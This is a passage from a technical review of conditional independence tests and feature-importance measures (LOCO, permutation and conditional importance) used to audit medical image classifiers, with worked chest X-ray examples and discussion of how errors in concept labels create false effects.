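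Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, calculate how much an imperfect sampler affects a test with a different payoff. They train a model to predict the outcome from all the features, and the bettor wins when a substitute value makes the model's prediction worse. For our question, the outcome would be the classifier's score, and a second model would predict that score from the concepts.

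In their bound, the damage in round n depends on the product of two errors, a_n and b_n. The first is the sampler's error, and the second measures how far the predictive model still is from ignoring a feature that is truly irrelevant. Leaving aside rounds in which the errors exceed these limits, the Type I error after N rounds is at most

α × exp(λ × Σ a_n b_n),

where λ is the stake. If both errors are 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds and the stake is 0.5, a 5% limit rises to only about 5.3%. If both are 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The errors should shrink as data accumulate. In a simple linear setting, Reyero-Lobo and colleagues find that the damage per round falls in proportion to 1/n², so the total stays limited however long the test runs. Earlier bounds considered only the sampler's error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n, and that sum grows forever.

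Their paper also explains why a theoretically inferior bet can win in practice. If the bettor knew exactly how the outcome depended on the features, the fastest-growing bet would be the ratio of the outcome's probability given all the features to its probability given all but the tested one. But she has to estimate this dependence, and her errors can outweigh the better bet's advantage. They compared an approximation to the ideal bet with simpler bets on the difference between two losses, using data on HIV mutations and drug resistance. No method rejected for a mutation with no effect. For a mutation with a small effect, most of the simpler bets rejected but the approximation didn't. All the methods rejected for a mutation with a large effect, but the approximation was slowest. Three mutations are too few to settle which bet is better in general.

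### What the speed of rejection measures

Teneggi and Sulam prefer to rank concepts by how quickly each test rejects, rather than by p-value, because a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. Two concepts can be significant at the same level even though one matters far more. In their simulations, stronger dependence led to faster rejection. But they had no theorem about the rejection times of their tests and left this as an open question, so the guarantee against false alarms does not cover the order of the ranking.

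Speed also depends on how common the finding is. In the first game above, 60% of enlarged hearts had an effusion, and a 25-point gap took about 200 patients to detect. If only 5% had one, the real and substitute values would usually be the same, most rounds would have no payoff, and the same gap would take about 1,000 patients to detect. A rare finding can therefore rank well below a common one even if both change the classifier's flag rate by the same amount.

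## How large is a concept's conditional importance?

A p-value doesn't measure how much a finding matters, because it also depends on the number of images. Version 2 responds to effusion only when the heart is enlarged. With 400 images of enlarged hearts, its 25-point gap gives a p-value of about one in a billion. A 1-point gap, which few radiologists would care about, would give much the same p-value with 250,000 such images, since an effect 25 times smaller needs 25² = 625 times as many.

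A confidence interval shows both the size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. With 400 enlarged hearts, the 95% interval for Version 2's gap runs from about 17 to 33 points. With 40 enlarged hearts and the same proportions, it would run from about −1 to 51 points, so the data would fit a very large effect about as well as no effect.

### Points and bits

The table compares Version 2 with Version 1, which responds only to heart size.

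| Measure of effusion's importance | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in flag rates, all patients | 40 points | 51 points |
| Gap, enlarged hearts | 0 | 25 points |
| Gap, normal hearts | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two gaps, weighted by number of patients | 0 | 10 points |
| Mutual information, all patients | 0.10 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Mutual information given heart size | 0 | 0.027 bits |

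The average of 10 points combines a gap of 25 points for the 400 patients with enlarged hearts and a gap of zero for the other 600. The average over only the patients with an effusion would be 20 points, because 80% of them have enlarged hearts. A linear regression of the flags on heart size and effusion would give 16 points, because it gives more weight to heart-size groups in which effusion varies more. A single figure therefore means little unless the auditor says which patients it averages over. The radiologist asked about patients with enlarged hearts, for whom the gap is 25 points.

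An average gap can also hide opposite effects, as it does for Version 3, the asymmetry detector. Mutual information avoids this, because it measures how much uncertainty about the prediction disappears when we learn the concept, whichever way the prediction moves. Its conditional form is

I(Ŷ; Z_j | Z_S) = H(Ŷ | Z_S) − H(Ŷ | Z_S, Z_j),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. For an event with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. Version 2 flags 38% of all images, so its uncertainty is 0.96 bits. Heart size reduces this to 0.57 bits, and effusion then reduces it to 0.54. For Version 3, a left opacity gives no information on its own and a full bit once we know about the right lung. Conditional mutual information is zero exactly when the prediction and the concept are conditionally independent. Its drawbacks are that bits are harder to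 interpret than points and don't show whether an effusion raises or lowers the flag rate.

### Measuring importance by prediction error

With graded findings and long lists, researchers more often measure how much worse a model predicts without the concept. Let m be a model that predicts an outcome Y from features X, and let L be its loss, such as the squared error. Two of the three common measures are the extreme cases of König and colleagues' relative importance. *Permutation importance* draws the replacement value X′_j with nothing held fixed:

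PFI_j = E[L(Y, m(X′_j, X_{-j}))] − E[L(Y, m(X))].

*Conditional feature importance* draws the replacement, X̃_j, with all the other features held fixed:

CFI_j = E[L(Y, m(X̃_j, X_{-j}))] − E[L(Y, m(X))].

The third measure, *leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), trains a second model, m_{-j}, without the feature:

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, m_{-j}(X_{-j}))] − E[L(Y, m(X))].

Conditional feature importance needs a conditional sampler. Blesch and colleagues use an adversarial random forest, a collection of decision trees that learns to tell real records from artificial ones. Each round makes the artificial records more realistic, until the trees do no better than chance. The fitted forest can then draw one feature given any subset of the others without retraining. A single draw is noisy, so Blesch and colleagues average the loss over several draws for each case.

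Because effusion is not an input to an image classifier, the hospital can fit a small model that predicts the classifier's flag (the outcome Y) from the recorded findings. For Version 2, the best model predicts 0.90 for enlarged hearts with an effusion, 0.65 for enlarged hearts without one, and 0.10 for normal hearts. Its mean squared error is 0.112. The best model that omits effusion has an error of 0.118, so effusion's LOCO is 0.006. Its conditional feature importance is 0.012, and its permutation importance is 0.0135.

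Effusion alone accounts for 24% of the variance in the flags, but adds only 2.5% once heart size is in the model.

LOCO is exactly half of conditional feature importance here, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this always holds for squared error and ideal models. Replacing a feature's value adds random error, whereas a model refitted without the feature predicts the average, which halves the extra error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also list formulas for the same quantity that other researchers had sorted into separate families of methods. With a logarithmic loss, LOCO equals the conditional mutual information, which is 0.027 bits for Version 2.

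### What a value of zero means

All three measures are zero for Version 1, although its marginal gap is 40 points. The best small model for Version 1 ignores effusion, so replacing or removing effusion makes no difference. The zero is surprising for permutation importance, because shuffling takes no account of the other features. Ewald and colleagues linked permutation importance to marginal independence and concluded that it was unsuitable for detecting conditional independence.

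Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They prove that for the best possible predictor, each of the three measures is zero exactly when Y ⟂ X_j | X_{-j}, meaning that the feature X_j adds no information about Y beyond what the other features provide. The conditioning happens during training, when a good model learns not to use such a feature.

The proof assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and that the outcome is either a function of the features plus independent noise or one of two classes whose probability depends on the features. Flags meet the second assumption, but a graded score might not. If an effusion spread the scores out more without changing their average, a measure based on squared error would be zero even though the scores depended on effusion.

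Trained models only approximate the best predictor, and this affects the three measures differently. Shuffling for permutation importance creates combinations that the model rarely or never saw in training, so its predictions on them can be erratic. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, earlier work found that a t-test on permutation importance fails to control its Type I error when features are highly correlated, and they know of no fully valid test for this measure. Conditional feature importance is more robust, since it needs only an accurate model or an accurate sampler to identify an irrelevant feature. For example, if the small model ignored effusion, the measure would be zero for Version 1 even if the sampler gave too few enlarged hearts an effusion. LOCO needs no sampler, but it compares two trained models, and both have errors.

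Confidence intervals are also difficult to construct when the true importance is at or near zero, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) explain in *Feature Importance*. With a sample of size n, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the true importance is well above zero, but in proportion to 1/n when it is exactly zero. The error's distribution changes too. They know of no interval that is valid for all values and also suitably short at zero. They therefore widen the usual interval slightly, which keeps it valid but makes it longer than necessary for unimportant features.

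### Why refitting measures the data

Suppose the hospital uses Version 1 and wants to know whether effusion affects the model's predictions. A data scientist trains two new models to predict the diagnosis from the findings, one with effusion and one without. If effusion helps to predict heart failure among patients with similar hearts, the model with effusion will be more accurate and LOCO will be positive. Version 1 does not use effusion, but LOCO cannot show this because it compares only the two new models.

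The opposite error is also possible. Even if a mammography model responds to the make of the machine, LOCO would be zero at a clinic where the make is unrelated to cancer, because new models trained without that information would do equally well.

Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance value can describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Refitting is suited to describing the algorithm and the process. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that refitting depends on the training algorithm, but they regard every model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data, so for them LOCO and conditional feature importance have the same target. This view makes sense for a scientist studying a disease, but less sense for an auditor, who is responsible for one particular model.

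Even when the model is kept fixed, the auditor should use the classifier's own output as the outcome, as in the calculations for Version 2, rather than the diagnosis. Swapping a feature's values can change the predictions without making them less accurate, as in König and colleagues' simulation. When the outcome is the classifier's output, refitting is harmless because the data scientist refits only the small model that describes the flags, not the classifier.

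Even a scientist shouldn't rely on one fitted model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that the error in both measures depends mainly on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. A larger test set doesn't reduce that shortfall, and two equally accurate networks can give the same feature different importances. They recommend averaging the predictions of several models and then measuring importance for the combined model. Averaging the separate importance values is less effective because it leaves each model's shortfall in place. An auditor can't follow this advice for the classifier itself, because the hospital doesn't use the combined model, but could follow it for the small model.

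### When two findings carry the same information

If effusion and a blunted costophrenic angle always occur together, each is conditionally unimportant given the other. Near-duplicates come close to this. Suppose a different classifier has the score

0.1 + 0.4 × effusion + 0.4 × blunted angle.

Each finding is present in half of the images, and in 98% of images the two are either both present or both absent. The variance of the score is 0.157. Leaving out both findings removes all of that variance, but leaving out only one removes just 0.003, or 2%, because the other finding almost replaces it.

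Verdinelli and Wasserman call this *correlation distortion*. For a linear model with weights β, they write LOCO as a product:

LOCO_j = β_j² × E[(X_j − E[X_j | X_{-j}])²].

A feature's conditional importance is its squared weight times the variance it still has once we know the other features. If two features have correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves 75% of the importance, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%. At a correlation of 1, neither feature has any conditional importance, however large the weights. Correlation between features reduces the power of statistical tests for the same reason.

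One reply is that the small value is correct. Verdinelli and Wasserman say so, because dropping one of two identical features loses no accuracy. They worry that users will read a value of zero as "the model doesn't depend on this feature". A radiologist who can already see that the angle is blunted learns almost nothing more about the score from the word "effusion". She would go wrong only if she then also dismissed the blunted angle because it adds little once she knows about the effusion.

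Another response is to change the measure. Verdinelli and Wasserman divide LOCO by its second factor, which recovers the squared weight in a linear model. In the example, 0.0031/0.0196 = 0.16, or 0.4². In nonlinear models, this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Their *decorrelated LOCO* goes further and estimates what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others. To compute it, they combine each value of the feature with every combination of the rest, including combinations that hardly ever occur. The effusion and the angle would disagree in half of these artificial records, compared with 2% of real images, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates.

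In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, a feature W affected the outcome, and another was close to 3W². Many artificial combinations fell where there were no data, and decorrelated LOCO came out much too small. The confidence interval for decorrelated LOCO becomes infinitely long when two features are perfectly correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer that to a value of zero, because the user can then see that the data can't separate the two features. But for general use they recommend the simpler version, LOCO divided by its second factor.

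Permutation importance also resists the shrinkage for the same reason. In the example, it is 0.08 for each finding, about 13 times the conditional feature importance. So the two measures can give zero importance to the same features and still give very different values for the rest.

An easier option is to report the marginal value beside the conditional one. Effusion alone accounts for 98% of the variance of this score, but adds only 2% to what the blunted angle accounts for. A reader needs both figures to see that effusion is redundant. Even together, they don't show whether the classifier gives effusion any weight. For Version 1, effusion also has a large marginal value, but its conditional value is zero because the classifier responds to something else.

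### Testing findings in groups

If two findings are hard to separate, an auditor can test them together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with a single feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, recomputing LOCO for the pair, and continuing until the group contains every feature. A jump in LOCO indicates that the newly added feature shares information with the group. In the example, adding the blunted angle to effusion would raise the share of variance from 2% to 100%.

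*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (Paillard, Collas and colleagues, 2025) builds the groups automatically. The method arranges the features in a tree, joining the most similar ones at the bottom and larger groups further up. For each group, it resamples all members together given the features outside the group, and measures how much the model's loss increases. It repeats this on ten splits of the data and uses a t-test to obtain a p-value. No group can have a smaller p-value than the larger groups that contain it. A tree of p features has 2p − 1 groups, so the method doesn't have to test every possible subset.

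They tested the method on brain scans from 1,616 people, of whom 327 had Alzheimer's disease, 529 had mild cognitive impairment and the rest were healthy. The features were the density of grey matter in 116 brain regions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.94. For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment, the method identified regions that earlier studies had linked to the disease, including the hippocampi, the putamen and the thalamus. The left and right caudate nuclei mattered as a pair but not individually, so a method that tested only single regions would have missed them. Their correlation was 0.84, which in a linear model would leave each with at most 29% of its importance once the other was known.

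The study measured how much worse the model predicted the diagnosis, so the caudate result is about information on the disease as well as what changes the model's output. The t-test is also a weak point because it treats the ten splits as independent, although their training sets overlap heavily. The software from Burk and colleagues offers a t-test that corrects for repeated splits. In simulations with 124 features and 400 cases, however, the method controlled the chance of one or more false alarms, even when the correlations were very high.

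Grouping has limits when all the features are highly correlated. Paillard and colleagues also used recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 1,234 healthy people to predict whether their eyes were open or closed. All 442 features had correlations above 0.9 with each other, and the basic method found nothing significant. They then added a rule that divides a group's importance among its members when the members' individual importance values have vanished. This rule picked out 55 features, mostly rhythms of about 10 cycles per second at the back of the head, which physiologists have long associated with closed eyes. A model using only these 55 features kept 96% of the full model's performance.

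The rule has no proven limit on false alarms. It also changes what is being measured, because a feature can now receive importance without adding anything to the others. Even the basic group test doesn't show that every member of a group matters. For Version 1, the group containing heart size and effusion would be very important, although all of that importance comes from heart size.

### Asking for the most informative finding next

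Conditional importance can also guide a classifier during prediction. In *information pursuit*, the classifier selects a series of questions, such as "Is there an effusion?", and a separate network answers each one from the image. The classifier bases its diagnosis only on these answers.

Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, set out the basic rule. The first question is the one whose answer has the most mutual information with the label. Each later question is the one with the most information given the answers so far:

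next question = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y | answers so far).

The classifier stops when no remaining question would add more than a small amount. The rule conditions on this patient's actual answers, so it works with one stratum at a time, as the radiologist did.

Suppose the hospital built such a classifier to reproduce Version 2's flags from the two findings. Heart size carries 0.39 bits of information about the flag and effusion 0.17, so the classifier would check heart size first. If the heart were normal, effusion would add no information and the classifier would stop. If the heart were enlarged, effusion would add 0.067 bits, so the classifier would check it next. With the near-duplicate findings, the classifier would check one and probably never the other, whereas a one-at-a-time audit could dismiss both.

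Estimating the information exactly takes a lot of computation, so newer versions train one network to choose the questions and another to make the diagnosis. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also give the first network a measure of how uncertain each answer is, and penalise it in training for relying on wrong answers. The table compares their version with a standard one that always uses every question.

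| Images | Accuracy, every question | Accuracy, uncertainty-aware | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 81% | 90% | 23.5 of 38 |
| Breast ultrasound | 86% | 89% | 7.0 of 7 |
| Knee X-rays | 53% | 60% | 7.2 of 10 |

On breast ultrasound, the method used almost every question and was still more accurate, so the gains can't all come from choosing fewer questions. The penalty for wrong answers probably helped, and this penalty requires images on which experts have labelled the true findings. *IP-CRR* (2025) applies information pursuit to written chest X-ray reports instead of images, and allows "unknown" as a third answer.

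The rule considers only the next question, so it can miss findings that are informative only in combination. For Version 3, neither opacity is informative alone, so the classifier would stop before the first question. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, tested this with simulated cases that included one such pair of findings. Choosing by information gave an accuracy of 70% to 81% with two to seven questions. Their method, ReCAP, instead chooses the question expected to separate the most pairs of patients with different diagnoses. It reached 80% with two questions and 81% to 84% with more. With one question, its accuracy was 51%, compared with 62% for choosing by information, because one finding in the pair is useless without the other. ReCAP also favours questions that divide patients evenly, and it lost its advantage when the simulation contained no pair of findings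 that was informative only in combination.

Across five sets of medical images, the original form of information pursuit used an average of 4.7 findings and was 83.8% accurate. A model that used every finding, 11.6 on average, was 84.5% accurate, so much of the information in the other findings was redundant. ReCAP was 85.8% accurate and reported 2.0 findings, but it checks more findings than it reports because it deletes those that don't affect the diagnosis. On knee X-rays, it checked 5.4 findings and reported 2.9.

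A short list of findings is a useful explanation only if the findings are in the image. The original method relied on at least one wrong finding in 27.1% of its correct diagnoses. ReCAP reduced this to 9.6%.

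## Where do the concept values come from, and what do errors in them do?

In the examples so far, the hospital knew the true size of every heart and whether every patient had an effusion. In a real audit, every source of these values contains errors. Errors in heart size are especially harmful because they can make effusion seem important to a classifier that ignores it.

### Radiologists who read the images

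The most direct source of concept values is a radiologist who looks at each image and records the findings. Some findings are faint, and radiologists differ in how clear a finding must be before they record it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that five radiologists independently read 500 CheXpert images. All five saw atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 32 images and none saw it in 200, so they disagreed about the other 268.

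Radiologists agree more on other findings. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) compared each radiologist with the majority vote using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.7 for nine findings, though these values are slightly inflated because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

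What readers know about the patient may also affect what they record. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees. For enlarged hearts, readers who mentioned the patient's clinical context matched the original report 5.9 percentage points more often than readers who didn't. Sharma and colleagues point out that the request for an X-ray often implies the answer, for example when the patient has known heart failure. If so, a record of "enlarged heart" partly reflects the known diagnosis. The effect may be small, because when they compared readers of the same image, the average advantage across all findings was only 1.4 points.

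### Labels taken from reports

Annotating hundreds of thousands of images by hand is too expensive, so most large public collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to check such labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed that a labelled finding was present.

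| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 images, so it could easily be off by 20 points. The percentages also don't measure how many enlarged hearts and effusions the labels missed.

Most of the errors seem to come from the software. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the 120 CheXpert images, and the written report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The software often misread negations. For example, it labelled one patient as having pneumonia although the report said that nothing suggested it.

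Reports also omit some findings. A radiologist may not mention a slightly large heart in a patient with obvious pneumonia, and many researchers treat a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it.

Large language models read reports more accurately than older software. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with the existing labels of a public collection of CT scans. Radiologists reviewed 97 disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. But a label can match the report and still be wrong about the image. For 619 of 1,000 chest X-rays in the RSNA project, most of the radiologists' votes went against the labels that language models had suggested.

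For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 images without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the images. How well the image labels matched the report labels depended strongly on the finding, and the choice of labels could change which classifier ranked as most accurate.

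### Concept predictors

A hospital can also train a network to recognise findings and use its outputs as concept scores. Such a network picks up mistakes from its training labels and makes others of its own. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) reports a network trained on CheXpert with an average accuracy of 75% over 13 concepts. This average doesn't show whether the errors were mostly false alarms or missed findings, which have different effects on an audit.

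A concept predictor normally outputs a value even if the image contains no evidence either way. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues give the example of a bowel cancer scan in which the lymph nodes aren't visible. The predictor will still output a value for whether they look abnormal, and that value will look the same as one based on clear evidence.

The score for one concept can also carry information about others. Furby and colleagues show how this happens using pictures of playing cards. In one version of the data, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from training which card belonged to which label. Graded scores make this problem worse, because a number between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or no. The score for the four of clubs could be used to predict accurately whether the six and nine of diamonds were in the picture, though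 the true labels were not directly linked.

Furby and colleagues measured this with the Oracle Impurity Score, which involves training small models to predict each concept's true value, first from another concept's true value and then from that other concept's score. The measure is 0 if the scores are exactly as informative about other concepts as the true values are, and 1 if every score can predict every other concept. It was 0.26 for the cards that always appeared in the same combinations and about 0.2 for more varied ones. An auditor could check a heart-size score the same way, but would need true labels for some images.

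### Similarity to a phrase

A vision-language model can score a concept without labels. It turns the image and a phrase such as "pleural effusion" into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. This makes it easy to test thousands of concepts, as *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* does. Fytas and colleagues describe a version that scores several phrases for each finding and keeps the highest score.

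The errors arise because the model is trained to match each image with its own report. Reports that mention an effusion often mention a large heart as well, so a large heart can raise the similarity to "pleural effusion" even when there is no fluid. Furby and colleagues describe a bird photograph that such a model matched with "long tail with white stripes" although the tail was hidden, presumably because the model had recognised the species. Reports also use the word "effusion" to say that there isn't one, which may make the phrase a weaker signal.

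Concept values may be especially unreliable for position. In tests on artificial images, *Visual concept ranking* agreed well with the true effects for six pairs of concepts, such as circle and square, but failed for the two position pairs, left/right and top/bottom. The scores may not have recorded position properly, although the problem could be elsewhere in the method. This weakness would matter to a radiologist who wanted to distinguish left-sided from right-sided effusions.

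### What errors in heart size do

Version 1 responds only to heart size, and flags 80% of enlarged hearts and 10% of normal ones. Suppose the hospital records effusions perfectly, but records 20% of enlarged hearts as normal and 10% of normal hearts as enlarged.

| Recorded heart size | Effusion | Images | Truly enlarged | Version 1 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | Present | 198 | 97% | 78% |
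| Enlarged | Absent | 182 | 70% | 59% |
| Normal | Present | 102 | 47% | 43% |
| Normal | Absent | 518 | 6% | 14% |

Effusion now seems to matter by 19 points among hearts recorded as enlarged and by 29 points among the rest, although its true conditional effect is zero. This happens because the classifier responds to the true heart size, and effusion gives information about that size that the record lacks. As the fourth column shows, a heart recorded as enlarged almost certainly is enlarged if there is also an effusion, but there is a 30% chance that the record is wrong if there isn't.

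Errors can even reverse the sign of an effect. In the earlier classifier, an effusion lowered the flag rate by 10 points among enlarged hearts and by 5 among normal ones. With the same faulty record, an effusion would seem to raise the rate by 9 and 21 points, respectively.

The damage also depends on how common the finding is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. A labeller with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity would label as sick all 1,000 sick patients and 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. Judged against those labels, a perfect classifier would appear to miss nearly half the cases. In a conditional audit using such labels for a finding this rare, nearly half of the images in the "present" stratum would lack the finding.

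### Why more images make it worse

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that a false effect appears in linear regression whenever the conditioning variable contains error and is related to both the variable under test and the outcome. In their example, ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days. Holding the temperature fixed removes the association. When people's ratings of the heat were held fixed instead, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

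The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true value, so more error means lower reliability. The hospital's record of heart size is right for 86% of images, but its reliability is only about 0.5.

As with the faulty conditional sampler, larger samples make the false finding look more certain, because they reduce chance variation but not the gaps of 19 and 29 points. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic, which must exceed 3.84 for significance, would be about 5 with 100 images, 53 with 1,000 and 528 with 10,000. The real effect in Version 2 gave 28 with 1,000 images.

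Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists regard as good. The Type I error rate of a test at the 5% level rose from 9% with 300 cases to 16% with 3,000 and 25% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger samples.

Errors in the record of effusion are usually less harmful. If heart size is correct and the errors are random, a classifier that ignores effusion will still appear to ignore it, and a real effect will only look smaller. But the errors may not be random. If a concept predictor gives higher effusion scores to patients with pulmonary oedema, effusion will seem important to a classifier that responds to oedema. If the heart-size score carries information about effusion, holding that score constant also partly holds effusion constant, and a real effect can disappear. The errors may also be related to the prediction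 if the scores come from the classifier's own representation, since a shadow that looks like fluid could then distort both the effusion score and the prediction.

### Concepts left off the list

Leaving a concept off the list is like recording it with no accuracy. If the hospital left out heart size, effusion would seem to matter to Version 1 by the full 40 points. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that authors may say they controlled for something when they did not.

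Suppose that effusion makes no difference once we know about an omitted concept. Within a stratum, the false gap is then

(effect of the omitted concept on the flag rate) × (difference in how common it is with and without an effusion).

In the earlier breakdown of Version 2's enlarged hearts, oedema raised the flag rate by 50 points. It was also 50 points more common in patients with an effusion (80%) than in those without (30%). Multiplying these two differences gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which accounts for the entire 25-point gap. More images would again only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

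The formula also implies that an omitted concept can explain a 25-point gap by itself only if it changes the flag rate by at least 25 points and is at least 25 points more common in one group than in the other. If nobody can think of such a concept, the finding is more credible.

*Visual concept ranking* reports an experiment with models trained on artificial images in which one feature went with the label and another usually went against it. In the test images, both features went with the label. A simple correlation between the similarity scores and the model's output gave the right direction for the second feature only 18% of the time, probably because it didn't hold the first feature fixed. A method that used the model's internal activations was right 92% of the time with similarity scores from the same kind of model, so poor scores were probably not the main problem.

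### Graded findings recorded as present or absent

Even if every measurement is perfect, effusion can seem important when "enlarged" is held fixed, because enlarged hearts still differ in width, as in the earlier example of moderately enlarged and very large hearts.

For example, suppose that heart width, effusion size and the classifier's score are all normally distributed. Effusion size and the score each have a correlation of 0.7 with heart width and are otherwise unrelated, so their correlation with each other is 0.49. Controlling for exact width reduces this to zero. Controlling only for whether a heart is in the wider or narrower half reduces it to 0.26, and using five groups of equal size reduces it to 0.09. A correlation of 0.09 would still be statistically significant about half the time with 500 images and nearly always with 2,000.

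Reducing effusion to present or absent doesn't create a false effect. If the score is unrelated to effusion size among images with the same heart width, it is also unrelated to whether the effusion exceeds some limit. But the reduction makes the test less powerful. Splitting a normally distributed concept at its median keeps only 64% of its variance, so the hospital would need over 50% more images to detect a weak linear effect. The hospital should use measurements where it has them, especially for the conditioning concepts.

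### Checks and corrections

The hospital can repeat the test with a second source of labels. Suppose it has two records of heart size with unrelated errors, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among images that both record as enlarged, the false gap for Version 1 falls from 19 points to 3. If both make the same errors, the gap stays at 19. The two sources should therefore work differently, for example a radiologist who sees only the image and software that reads only the report. Several language models that read the same report will all miss what it leaves out. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, because its second labeller was told to follow the conventions of the first.

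With only one source, the hospital can assume some error rates and undo their effect. For any group of patients, the true number of enlarged hearts is approximately

(number recorded as enlarged − (1 − specificity) × size of the group) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Of the 300 patients with an effusion, 198 are recorded as having enlarged hearts, so the estimate is (198 − 30)/0.7 = 240, the correct number. The same correction for flagged patients gives a flag rate of 80% with or without an effusion, and the false gap disappears. If the hospital wrongly assumed a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a gap of 12 points would remain, so it should try a range of values, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommend. In their data on personality and drug use, one trait added to the prediction only if the reliability of the scores was at least 0.78, and their own estimates of that reliability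 averaged 0.74.

This correction assumes that the error rates are the same with and without an effusion, and for flagged and unflagged images. That may be false, since fluid can hide the border of the heart. The correction also makes the result less certain. In simulations by Westfall and Yarkoni, detecting a moderate effect took about 200 cases when the conditioning variable was measured perfectly, 400 when its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when its reliability was 0.4.

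A radiologist can estimate the error rates by checking a random subset of the images by hand. The subset needs to include images recorded as normal, because the missed enlarged hearts are among them. If the subset is large enough, the hospital can compare the error rates with and without an effusion instead of assuming they are equal. A subset with 100 truly enlarged hearts would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. These estimates assume the radiologist is correct, so for doubtful images it is safer to have two readers and a third to settle disagreements, as Fytas and colleagues did.

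The hospital can also include a control concept that the classifier can't respond to directly, such as swollen ankles, which a chest X-ray doesn't show. If swollen ankles were as common as effusions both among patients with enlarged hearts and among those with normal hearts, they would seem to matter to Version 1 by the same 19 and 29 points. The hospital would then know that its record of heart size is poor or that its list is missing a concept, but not which. The control has to be related to heart size about as strongly as effusion is, because an unrelated one, such as a coin toss, would seem not to matter however bad the record was.

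## What have conditional analyses found in medical images?

Researchers have run conditional analyses on skin lesion images, brain scans and chest X-rays. The studies differ in the outcome they measure and in what they hold fixed, so "important" may not mean the same thing from one paper to another.

### Skin lesions and the ABCD rule

Dermatologists can distinguish melanoma from harmless moles with the ABCD rule, which scores a lesion's asymmetry, border, colours and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). A combined score above a threshold suggests melanoma. Reimers and colleagues asked whether neural networks depend on the same features, although nobody trains them on the rule. They studied how the features relate to the model's prediction when the true diagnosis is held fixed.

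A saliency map can't be used to answer this question, because asymmetry is a property of the whole lesion and has no location in the image. Only one of the study's twelve features, the coloured patches that appear beside some moles, corresponds to a region.

The researchers trained 15 models that each predict one diagnosis, either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). They also trained an ensemble of five networks, modelled on the winner of a 2019 competition, that predicts eight diagnoses. This gave them 23 predictions to test.

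They ran three tests on each feature at the 1% level. The simplest subtracts the average prediction for a diagnosis from each prediction with that diagnosis, does the same for the feature, and squares the correlation between the remainders. The result is significant if it exceeds 99% of the values from 1,000 random shuffles. The other two tests use decision trees and kernels, and can also detect nonlinear relations.

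The analysis began with a check on four features that should be irrelevant. The table shows for how many of the 23 predictions each test still found such a feature relevant.

| Feature | Linear test | Decision-tree test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the lesion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomised symmetry measure | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Image number | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Class from an unrelated set of handwritten digits | 0 | 0 | 2 |

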